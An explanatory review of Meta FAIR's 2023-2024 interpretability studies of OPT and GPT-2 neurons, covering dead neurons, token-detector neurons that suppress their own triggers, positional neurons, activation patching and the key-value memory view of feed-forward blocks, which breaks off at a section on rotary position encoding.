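# Meta FAIR's studies of neurons and information flow in language models, 2023 to 2024

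## The three papers and the parts of a language model they examine

A language model is a program that takes a text and predicts what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost every large language model in use is a transformer, a neural network that passes each token through a stack of similar layers. A transformer's behavior depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts on large amounts of text. No engineer chose those numbers one by one, so even a model's developers cannot simply look up how it arrives at a prediction. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out. In 2023 and 2024, a small group at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, released three linked interpretability papers.

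*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines when the neurons in Meta's OPT models switch on. It reports that some never do, some are reserved for particular tokens, and some respond to position in the text. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces individual predictions back to the components that contributed most to them. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) turns that tracing method into an open-source program.

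All three papers came out as preprints months before their conference versions. Voita and colleagues posted the neuron study in September 2023 and published it in August 2024 in the Findings volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) meeting in Bangkok. Ferrando and Voita posted their preprint on 27 February 2024, revised it in April, and presented the work that November in Miami at EMNLP, another large conference on language processing. Tufanov and colleagues posted the paper on their program in April 2024 and presented it in the demonstrations track of the Bangkok meeting, three months before Ferrando and Voita presented the method it uses.

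Elena Voita and Javier Ferrando co-wrote all three papers. Voita was a research scientist at FAIR from November 2022 until 2024, and her web page groups the papers together as her work on the interpretability of large language models. Ferrando worked on them as an intern from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona. Christoforos Nalmpantis of Meta co-wrote the neuron study. Igor Tufanov and Karen Hambardzumyan, who was also at University College London, co-wrote the paper on the tool.

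### One token's path through a transformer

Interpretability researchers still use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it has only 12 layers. When the model processes the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it looks up the embedding of the last token, "to", which is a list of 768 numbers learned during training. It then adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token.

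The name "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Layers only add to this vector, so at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Because the end result is a sum, one can work out how much each term contributed, and all three papers depend on that.

Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through its attention block. In GPT-2 small, this block has 12 attention heads working in parallel. Each head gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It passes the vector at each of those positions through a fixed linear map and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream of the current token. Only attention heads move information between positions, so without them the vector above "to" could contain nothing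 about Mary.

The feed-forward block comes second and processes one position at a time. A linear map turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, a simple nonlinear function changes each of the 3,072 separately, and another linear map brings them back to 768. In these papers, a neuron is one of the 3,072 values in the middle. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and in this example "Mary" should get a high probability.

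There is more reason to study individual values in the middle of the feed-forward block than individual numbers among the 768 in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that one could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. The nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block acts on each neuron separately, so the axes there can't be freely rotated without changing the model's behaviour. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that one neuron corresponds to one recognisable feature of the text.

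### What a firing neuron adds

A neuron has an input vector *k*, which determines its value, and an output vector *v*, which it adds to the residual stream after scaling it by that value. A made-up model with a two-dimensional residual stream and three tokens is enough to show the arithmetic. (Real models also rescale the vector at various points, which the example leaves out.)

Suppose the residual stream is (3, 1), the neuron's input vector is (1, −1) and its output vector is (−0.5, 1). Multiplying the residual stream by the input vector entry by entry and summing gives 3 − 1 = 2. OPT's nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's value is 2. The neuron then adds 2 × (−0.5, 1) = (−1, 2) to the residual stream, which becomes (2, 3).

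On its own the vector (−0.5, 1) tells a human reader nothing. Vocabulary projection makes it legible by multiplying it with the output matrix, exactly as the model does with its final vector. Suppose the matrix assigns "road" the vector (1, 0), "tea" (0, 1) and "the" (0.5, 0.5):

| Token | Score before | Projection of *v* | Added by the neuron (× 2) | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | 3 | −0.5 | −1 | 2 |
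| tea | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The neuron promotes "tea" and suppresses "road". If the model made its prediction at this point, it would give "tea" a probability of 51%, up from 9%.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, separated the two factors in that fourth column. The projection of *v* is a static score, the same for every text, which researchers can compute from the parameters without running the model. The neuron's value is a coefficient that changes with the input. In GPT-2, they found one output vector whose top-scoring tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". Researchers also apply the projection to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there,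 a method called the logit lens.

### When a neuron counts as firing

If the same neuron receives the residual stream (1, 3), the product is −2, ReLU turns it into 0, and the neuron adds nothing. In a ReLU model, then, a neuron "fires" exactly when its value is non-zero. Voita and colleagues' whole neuron study depends on this distinction, since they recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. They treated the distinction as trivial and put it in a footnote.

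Exact zeros are also very common in OPT. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023), a study from Apple, measured the share of zeros among the values entering the second linear map of the feed-forward block. The share was 97% in the OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses a smoother function called GELU, and 0% in Meta's Llama 7B.

Llama uses the newer design. Its feed-forward blocks use SwiGLU, a gated activation function that *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) describes as common in language models, with PaLM and Qwen as further examples. A gated neuron computes two products with the residual stream, a gate *g* and an input *u*, and its value is Swish(*g*) × *u*. Swish is a smooth variant of ReLU, defined as *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*)). For *g* = 2 it returns 1.76, and for *g* = −2 it returns −0.24, where ReLU would return zero.

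Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain how this affects neuron labeling in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. When the input *u* is negative, a neuron with a strongly positive gate subtracts its output vector. With a gate of 2 and an input of −1, the toy neuron has a value of −1.76, so it now promotes "road" and suppresses "tea". A weakly negative gate flips the sign again. They found neurons for which these small negative gate values clearly mattered, so treating Swish as a smooth version of ReLU can be misleading.

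Researchers can still choose a cut-off above which a neuron counts as "firing", but the count then depends on their choice. According to *ReLU² Wins* (2024), removing weak neuron outputs hardly hurts Llama's performance until the share removed passes about 70%. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead replaced Llama 7B's activation function with ReLU and trained the model further on 30 billion tokens, after which 62% of the values were exactly zero. This lets researchers identify firing neurons without choosing a cut-off, though only in a modified model.

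### Feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

When Voita and colleagues began, the leading account of what feed-forward blocks do came from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, a preprint that reached its conference in 2021. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and most earlier analysis had gone to attention. Leaving out constant terms, the block's output is

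FF(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

where *x* is the vector coming in, *f* the nonlinear function, and *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ the input and output vectors of neuron *i*. The formula has almost the same form as a key-value memory, a store in which a query matches certain keys and retrieves the values filed under them. On this view each key responds to a textual pattern, and the matching value promotes the tokens likely to come next. Their illustration is a key that responds to phrases about a period of time ending in "a", paired with a value that favours "while".

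The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, retrieved the 25 text openings that triggered each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in lower layers mostly matched surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while keys in upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows. To test the values, the researchers checked whether each value's top-scoring token was the actual next token in the text that most strongly triggered its key. Agreement was near zero through layer 10, then climbed to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. They suggested that vectors in the lower layers may not yet be in the same space as the output matrix, in which case vocabulary projection would give misleading results.

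The 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues broadened the claim about values from specific next tokens to concepts, and reported interpretable concepts at every depth. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same formula. It compares neurons with the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler parts.

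### Circuits and activation patching

Describing neurons one at a time does not explain how a model completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a given task. The Mary and John sentence is the standard example and comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which named the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested the same model on this task and measured an accuracy of 79.7%. The two figures need not conflict, because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and some third word may outscore both.

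A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that does roughly this. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to make the later "name mover" heads attend less to "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary" to the final position.

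The main evidence came from a refinement of activation patching that restricts the patch to chosen paths between components. In the basic experiment, the experimenter first runs the model on the Mary and John sentence and records how much the score of "Mary" exceeds that of "John". The experimenter then runs the model on a contrasting prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", and stores the output of every head. Finally, the experimenter runs the first sentence again, replaces one head's output with its stored value from the second prompt, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the lead of "Mary" shrinks, that head was carrying information the task needs.

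Setting a head's output to zero needs no contrasting prompt, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant background and removing it disturbs them. The three-name prompt keeps the grammar and removes only the repetition. But patching then measures a head's effect only relative to the contrasting prompt, so a head that does the same job on both prompts will show little or no effect, however much the prediction depends on it. Someone also has to write suitable pairs of prompts, which limits the method to tasks that fit a template.

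The other difficulty is the amount of computing required. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each one takes 144 runs per prompt, and testing every link from a head to one in a later layer takes 9,504. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads and about half a million such links, and each run is far slower. The experimenter must also average over many prompts. Interventions can also disturb what they measure. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copied the name only after the regular name movers were disabled.

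Ferrando and Voita gave all of this as their reason for not using patching. Their method needs only one ordinary run of the model on the text (a forward pass), with no contrasting prompt and no overwritten values. The neuron study had a similar motive. Voita and colleagues wrote that growing models were making interpretability research harder to enter, and they kept their analysis light enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). The largest OPT model they studied has 66 billion parameters and does not fit on one GPU, so they loaded one layer at a time, recorded which neurons fired, and kept the remaining layers in the computer's main memory.

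## Dead neurons and neurons that detect particular tokens

Voita and colleagues studied about seven of the OPT models that Meta released in 2022, ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the same Wikipedia articles, Reddit comments, Hacker News threads, mathematics problems and computer code through each model, over 5 million tokens in all. To find neurons that never fired, they used a larger sample of over 20 million tokens, which also included court opinions, European Parliament proceedings, medical abstracts and Stack Exchange posts.

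### Neurons that never fire

In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on the larger sample, and the researchers called these neurons dead. Each layer has 36,864 neurons, so 70% is almost 26,000 neurons that contributed nothing to any prediction on that sample. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often. Larger models had more dead neurons.

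Voita and colleagues suggested that this comes from the ratio of patterns to neurons. Early layers mostly represent shallow patterns, such as which word is present, and the number of these patterns is limited. A large model has enough neurons to dedicate one to a single pattern and, by implication, to leave some unused. Later layers have to represent fine-grained meanings, which far outnumber the neurons, so few neurons can be dedicated to a single meaning and none are left unused.

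A neuron that never fired on this sample might still fire on other text. The paper raises this possibility but does not estimate how often such a neuron could fire. As a rough calculation, if a neuron fires on a fraction *p* of tokens and tokens are independent, the chance that it never fires in 20 million tokens is (1 − *p*)^20,000,000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.5 in 10 million, so a dead neuron's true rate is probably below that limit. A neuron at the limit could still have fired about 27,000 times on the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training data. The real limit is higher because tokens are not really independent. A rare word tends to appear many times in one document and nowhere in most others, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

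A neuron's parameters can sometimes prove that it is unable to fire, which no amount of text can do. Most OPT models rescale the residual stream before each feed-forward block, using layer normalisation, and this limits how large a neuron's input can get. If the neuron's constant term is negative enough to outweigh the largest possible input, no text will make it fire. Voita and colleagues did not report such a check. They argued that it hardly matters for their explanation whether a neuron can never fire or fires only on an extremely rare pattern, because a neuron of the second kind would also be reserved for one pattern. That is reasonable, but both cases would then support the explanation, so the dead neurons are a weak test of it.

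The 350M model has no dead neurons, even though it has more neurons than the 125M model and the same shallow patterns of language to detect, so a surplus of neurons can't be enough to produce dead ones. Voita and colleagues pointed to layer normalisation. The other models normalise the input to each block but not the residual stream itself. The 350M model normalises the residual stream after adding each block's output, so its residual stream is no longer a plain sum. Voita and colleagues concluded that seemingly minor implementation details can make a large difference to interpretability. But according to the *OPT* documentation from Hugging Face, the company that hosts the models, the 350M model also uses narrower token embeddings, which need an extra linear map to reach the width of the residual stream. The neuron study did not include a model with only one of these differences, so it could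 not show which one matters.

### Dead neurons and the training method

A later paper, *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026), found evidence for a different cause. It studied Muon, a popular optimiser. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Muon transforms the update to a whole matrix at once, and in the matrices that feed the neurons, some rows can end up with very small updates. A neuron whose row barely changes contributes little to the output, so it receives a weak training signal and its row continues to barely change. In the researchers' experiments, a variant of Muon that gives every row an update of the same size eliminated the dead neurons. This is stronger evidence than a pattern across finished models, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect disappeared.

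They then looked at models that others had released, mainly Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model that Essential AI trained with Muon. Rnj-1 has gated neurons, which rarely output an exact zero, so Dewulf and colleagues needed another criterion. They froze the model, fed it text for 1,000 steps and calculated what updates Muon would have made. A neuron counted as dead if it met two conditions:

- in both of the matrices that feed it, its row had less than 1% of the average weight in the update
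- its typical activation was below 5% of the median for its layer

About 5,630 of Rnj-1's 524,288 neurons, or roughly 1%, met both criteria. Most were in the early layers, and they made up less than 0.1% of any layer beyond the tenth. The researchers repeated the test on four datasets of web text, code and mathematics, and 99.7% of the dead neurons were dead on all four, so it is unlikely that many were specialised for one of these kinds of text. In another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead. Dewulf and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, partly because they had no access to the models' training data and could not observe the neurons dying.

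Muon cannot explain the dead neurons in OPT, because Meta trained OPT with AdamW before Muon existed. But the result shows that neurons can die because of how a model learns, regardless of how many patterns its data contains. The 2023 explanation, a shortage of shallow patterns, would explain why the dead neurons cluster in early layers. The optimiser alone does not explain this, because Muon treats these matrices the same way at every depth.

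Developers can also cause dead neurons by using a training penalty that pushes neuron values towards zero. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that more than 30% of neurons were inactive at its recommended penalty. It counts a neuron as dead if it does not activate during one training step, which covers about a million tokens. This sample is a twentieth of the size of the one Voita and colleagues used, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

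### How to identify a token detector

Among the neurons that did fire in the first half of OPT, Voita and colleagues found many that responded to only a handful of tokens. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to pass a test with three steps:

1. Keep the neuron if between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its firings.
2. Of the tokens that trigger it, keep those that make it fire at least 95% of the times they occur.
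3. Call the neuron a detector if the tokens left after step 2 account for at least 95% of its firings.

Step 2 excludes neurons that depend on context. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times, 980 of them on "bank", but only in texts about rivers. It passes the first step. But if "bank" occurs 5,000 times in the sample, the neuron fires on it only about 20% of the time, so step 2 removes "bank" and the neuron doesn't count as a detector. The researchers also ignored the marker that OPT puts at the start of every text, because many neurons fire mostly on that marker. A neuron counted as a detector may therefore also fire very often on the marker.

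The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons and far fewer than the dead neurons in just one of its sparsest layers. Most detectors respond to several forms of the same word, with different capitalisation or endings. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary, because each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not. Voita and colleagues compared this to an ensemble, in which layers divide up the work instead of each refining the previous layer's result. A similar test for three-token sequences also found more detectors in larger models, with a sharp jump in the number of sequences covered at 30B.

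### The "school" neuron

Vocabulary projection shows what a detector does when it fires by converting the neuron's output vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The table gives three examples from the 66B model. An underscore stands for a space before the word, which OPT treats as part of the token.

| Neuron | Fires on forms of | Promotes | Suppresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, no. 13416 | title | `holder` (0.08), `holders` (0.07) | `_title` (−0.09), `title` (−0.08) |
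| Layer 5, no. 34220 | weather | `_patterns` (0.11), `_conditions` (0.10) | `antry` (−0.08), `bart` (−0.08), `Weather` (−0.07) |
| Layer 10, no. 23921 | school | `girl` (0.10), `boy` (0.09), `House` (0.09), `_district` (0.09) | `_School` (−0.15), `_SCHOOL` (−0.15) |

The neuron in layer 10 fires on seven tokens: "school", "School", "schools", "Schools" and "schooling" with a space in front, "School" without one, and the fragment "chool". That is more than the five in the first step of the test, presumably because the most common forms already account for 95% of the firings.

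The tokens the neuron promotes are plausible continuations of "school". "Girl" and "boy" have no space in front, so they complete "schoolgirl" and "schoolboy", while "district" with a space gives "school district". These promotions fit the key-value memory view, in which a neuron matches a pattern and promotes likely next tokens. More surprisingly, the seven most suppressed tokens that the paper prints are all forms of "school". Their scores, from −0.12 to −0.15, are larger in magnitude than those of any promoted token. One of them is the all-capitals "SCHOOL", which is not on the list of triggers, so the vector seems to point away from the word in general.

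The other examples are less clear. The two tokens that the "weather" neuron suppresses most are "antry" and "bart", fragments with no obvious link to weather. Another neuron in layer 10 fires on "he", "him" and "himself", but the four tokens it suppresses most are all forms of "his".

### Does OPT delete the current token?

Voita and colleagues concluded that these neurons remove information about the token the model has just read. Researchers had previously looked only at the tokens that a neuron promotes, and this suggested that a token's identity simply gets buried as layers add information about the next one. The argument for deliberate removal has these steps:

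1. The residual stream above "school" starts out storing that word, and by the last layer it has to encode a prediction of the next token.
2. ReLU never returns a negative number, so a detector that fires always adds a positive multiple of its output vector.
3. For over 80% of token detectors, the output vector has a negative projection on the tokens that trigger it.
4. The direction that vocabulary projection reads as "school" is also the direction that stores "school" as the current token.
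5. So when such a detector fires, it subtracts some of the current token's identity from the residual stream.

The figure in the third step is well above chance, since a random vector would point away from a given word about half the time. The fourth step is an assumption that the paper does not state explicitly. Vocabulary projection uses the output matrix, which in many models is separate from the input embeddings.

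OPT uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. Hugging Face lists them as tied by default, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) confirms this for the 125M and 350M models. When the "school" neuron subtracts the output direction for "school", it subtracts the same vector that the model put into the residual stream at the start, so the fourth step holds in that literal sense.

But tying also makes it hard to tell deletion from ordinary prediction. English rarely repeats a word immediately, so a good model should give "school" a low score right after "school". With tied embeddings, the starting vector tends to give its own token a high score, which the model then has to lower. A neuron that only lowered this score would look just like one that deletes the current token. The neuron for "he" fits prediction better than deletion. "He his" is almost never grammatical, so suppressing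 "his" after "he" helps predict the next token but doesn't directly erase "he".

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. They compared a version of OLMo-1B that uses a shared matrix for input and output with one that uses separate matrices. After alignment with a linear map, the shared matrix had an average similarity of 0.72 with the separate output matrix and 0.53 with the separate input matrix. They also found that prediction dominates the training of the shared matrix early on. They did not test OPT, but if the same is true there, the vector for "school" mostly reflects how the model predicts "school", and early layers may rely on other directions to recognise it.

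The neuron study could not settle this, partly because it recorded only whether neurons fired, not their activation values. Without those values, we can't tell whether the "school" neuron subtracts 1% of the original embedding or nearly all of it. The researchers also ran no ablations, which are experiments that switch off a component to see what changes. A useful ablation would be to train a classifier to recover the current token from later layers, first with the detectors on and then with them off. If the classifier did equally well both times, the detectors would not be deleting much.

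### Earlier evidence of deletion

Voita and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they had found the first example of a mechanism specialised in removing information from the residual stream, and they kept the claim in the 2024 conference version. Others had at least suggested such a mechanism before. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that certain neurons "may also be mechanisms for conditionally deleting information". Voita and colleagues cite that paper for another point. Gerstner and Schütze quote the remark but cite a 2022 paper for it.

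Elhage and colleagues started from the idea that space in the residual stream is limited. They reported "hints" that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading information and writing its negative. Their evidence was that some neurons have output vectors pointing nearly opposite to their input vectors, but they gave no count and named no neurons. The idea of deletion therefore predates the OPT study, but that study's evidence is more detailed and includes individual neurons, the words that trigger them and a percentage.

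### Newer models remove information later

Gerstner and Schütze made the same comparison of input and output vectors in 12 models with gated neurons, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A neuron with a clearly positive value adds more of what it detects, which they call enrichment, and one with a clearly negative value reduces it, which they call depletion.

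In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, about half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 wrote to a direction they also read from, and most of those were a type of enrichment neuron. Depletion neurons appeared mainly in the last few layers. The pattern is roughly reversed in OPT, where the detectors that suppress their own triggers are in the first half of the model, and in GPT-2, where Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found strongly negative similarities mostly in earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze concluded that gated models are quite different internally from older ones and questioned how far the earlier findings generalise.

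Gerstner and Schütze add that the detectors in OPT "may or may not be" depletion neurons by their definition. Voita and colleagues compared a neuron's output vector with the words that trigger it, while Gerstner and Schütze compared it with the neuron's input vector. These comparisons can give different results. By layer 10, for example, a neuron might detect "school" from a signal that earlier layers have added in a direction unrelated to the word's embedding. If the neuron then subtracted the embedding, it would count as a suppressing detector in Voita and colleagues' study but show a similarity near zero in Gerstner and Schütze's.

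Both results could also be true, because token detectors are such a small share of OPT's neurons that a similar group in Llama would hardly affect a layer's median. Finding out whether gated models have them would require running the token test on those models, with a cut-off for what counts as firing. Gerstner and Schütze do show that most early neurons in these models don't perform removal. Their example of late depletion also looks different from the "school" neuron. It is a neuron in OLMo-7B that often fires on punctuation when the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", and it suppresses "again". They suggest it may keep the model from choosing a similar but wrong next word, which has little to do with removing information about the current one.

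## Neurons that track position, and the key-value memory view

A token detector fires in response to the word the model has just read. Voita and colleagues also found neurons for which the word matters little or not at all. While looking for dead neurons, they noticed some neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text in all their data, so they searched for others whose firing depends on position.

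### How to measure dependence on position

The researchers used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the quantities are whether the neuron fires and where in the text the current token stands. They ran the models on Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and code, using only texts that filled all 2,048 positions, and calculated

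I = (1/T) Σₚ [ *f*ₚ log(*f*ₚ / *f*) + (1 − *f*ₚ) log((1 − *f*ₚ) / (1 − *f*)) ]

*T* is the number of positions, 2,048. *f*ₚ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position *p*, and *f* is its firing rate over all positions. The first term in the brackets compares the firing rate at *p* with the overall rate, and the second does the same for the rate of not firing. If the neuron fires equally often at every position, both logarithms are zero, and so is the score. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05.

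Three made-up neurons show what this cut-off lets through. The scores use natural logarithms and do not come from the paper.

| Firing behaviour | Score | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the first 1,024 positions, never afterwards | 0.693 | Yes |
| 60% of the time in the first half, 40% in the second | 0.020 | No |
| Always in the first 16 positions, never afterwards | 0.046 | No |

The top score is ln 2, the maximum for any on/off quantity. The 60/40 neuron scores 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020. Excluding it seems right, because position affects it only mildly. It would need a split of about 66/34 to pass.

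The 16-position neuron is a harder case because it fails the test with natural logarithms, even though position alone decides whether it fires. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether the neuron fires, which is small for a neuron that is off more than 99% of the time. With logarithms to base 2 it would score 0.066 and pass, but the paper does not state the base. A neuron that fires only at the start of a text has to cover at least 18 positions to pass with natural logarithms, or 12 with base 2. The test may therefore miss some of the neurons that prompted the search. The score also depends on text length, and with 512 positions instead of 2,048, the 16-position neuron would score 0.139 with natural logarithms.

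### Four firing patterns

Voita and colleagues plotted each positional neuron's firing rate against position and sorted the plots into four patterns:

- Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the position increases.
- Neurons with both extremes always fire in one range and never fire in another, usually on either side of a single threshold.
- Neurons with one extreme have a range where they always fire or a range where they never fire, but not both.
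- The remaining neurons have a firing rate that depends strongly on position but never settles at 0 or 1.

Each pattern has a strong and a weak version. For the patterns with extremes, including the oscillatory one, the firing rate in the extreme ranges is exactly 0 or 1 in the strong version and only close to 0 or 1 in the weak version. For the remaining neurons, the versions differ in how well the rate at one position predicts the rate at neighbouring positions.

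The second layer of the 125M model has ten strongly oscillatory neurons. Their firing ranges are similar but shifted along the text, so that together the ten neurons cover every position and none is redundant. One such neuron cannot identify a position because it fires in several separate ranges, but a combination of them narrows it down. Ten on/off values have only 1,024 possible combinations, so these neurons alone cannot distinguish all 2,048 positions. The model also has many neurons with a single threshold, and Voita and colleagues think these help it determine position fairly accurately.

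Oscillatory neurons were the most common positional type in models below 6.7B parameters, and the larger models had none. Between 13B and 66B, neurons with both extremes also disappeared, and neurons with one extreme became more common. The researchers took this as a hint that larger models rely less on absolute position and more on something meaningful. But a large model could still encode exact positions in the sizes of its neuron values, and the study did not record those sizes.

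Within each model, the number of positional neurons rose and fell twice, once over roughly the first third of the layers and once over the rest. The dead neurons and token detectors are also in the first third. Voita and colleagues suggested that models use position locally in the early layers, to detect short patterns, and in later layers to draw on longer contexts.

### Training without positional encoding

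OPT, like GPT-2, adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so its neurons can read position directly from the residual stream. To test whether positional neurons need this vector, Voita and colleagues trained two new 125M models for 300,000 batches each, one with the position vectors and one without. They used OpenWebText, which has 3 billion tokens, about a sixtieth the size of OPT's original training data.

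The model without position vectors still developed strong positional neurons. Many of them indicated whether a position was above or below some value, but none were oscillatory.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) describes how a model can infer position without a position vector. Since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the number of tokens that share a head's total attention weight of 1 grows with position. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the opening token gets a weight of 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third. By position 1,000, one more step changes the weight by only about a millionth. This signal can separate early positions from late ones but is poor for marking out many exact ranges, which may be why oscillatory neurons did not develop.

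Voita and colleagues examined the model with position vectors after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches, and found oscillatory neurons only at 300,000. The model without position vectors has to infer position, so it may have needed even more training to develop them. The amount of training might also partly explain why the largest OPT models lack oscillatory neurons, because developers often train larger models with bigger batches and therefore fewer of them.

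### The same neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether separately trained models develop the same neurons. They used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting parameters. For every neuron in one copy, they searched the other copies for the neuron whose values correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if this correlation exceeded a baseline of randomly mixed neurons by more than 0.5. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small.

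Gurnee and colleagues then applied Voita and colleagues' mutual-information procedure and found universal neurons with a variety of positional patterns, mostly in the first three layers. Positional neurons therefore occur in GPT-2 as well as OPT, and in more than one training run. Gurnee and colleagues found them somewhat puzzling, because training could have put whatever these neurons add directly into GPT-2's position vectors.

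Voita and colleagues ran no ablations, so the closest evidence of what positional neurons contribute comes from a follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025). It switched off universal neurons in five GPT-2 models. Prediction error rose significantly, and universal neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect. The result covers universal neurons as a group, so it does not show how much the positional ones matter.

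### The argument against the key-value memory view

Voita and colleagues used positional neurons to question the leading account of feed-forward blocks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. On the key-value memory view, each neuron matches a textual pattern and responds by promoting particular next tokens.
2. Strong positional neurons fire at certain positions whatever the text contains.
3. Their output vectors do not favour any meaningful set of tokens.
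4. So feed-forward blocks do some things that the view does not describe.

There is good evidence that the firing of these neurons does not depend on the text, because their firing patterns were the same for encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. The researchers gave no measurements to support their claim about the output vectors. They wrote only that the vectors "do not seem to encode meaningful distributions over vocabulary", and they printed no projections like those for the "school" neuron. A proper test would also include ordinary neurons from the same layers, because vocabulary projection may be unreliable in early layers and could produce meaningless lists of tokens for those neurons too.

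Even if both claims hold, the exceptions show that the key-value memory view is incomplete, but not that it is wrong about most neurons. The ten oscillatory neurons are about 0.3% of their layer, and token detectors partly fit the view. Voita and colleagues concluded only that the view is true of some neurons and that researchers still understand the role of feed-forward blocks poorly.

Defenders of the view can also loosen it, since the key-value formula still describes a positional neuron correctly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* calls the values "feature vectors" and does not require them to predict the next token. A positional neuron fits that description, but the looser view makes fewer testable predictions.

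Gurnee and colleagues provide stronger evidence that some output vectors do not promote tokens. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has unusually large weights, yet it affects the token scores more uniformly than any other neuron in the model. It appears to act through the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall spread. Adding a long vector that favours no token increases this divisor, which shrinks the gaps between the scores and makes the prediction less certain. When the researchers fixed the neuron at higher values, the prediction became less certain, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They also saw cases where a higher value made the prediction more certain, so this explanation may be too simple.

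Another neuron, in layer 4, affects an attention head in the next layer. When the neuron fires, the head attends more to the marker at the start of the text. In a typical head, this marker contributes a vector about 19 times shorter than those from other tokens, so the neuron in effect reduces the head's output.

### Models with rotary position encoding

Many newer models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of position vectors. Attention heads compare query and key vectors, and RoPE rotates each of these by an angle that depends on its token's position. The rotations partly cancel in the comparison, so position affects the result only through the distance between the two tokens. RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream, so neurons have no position vector to read.

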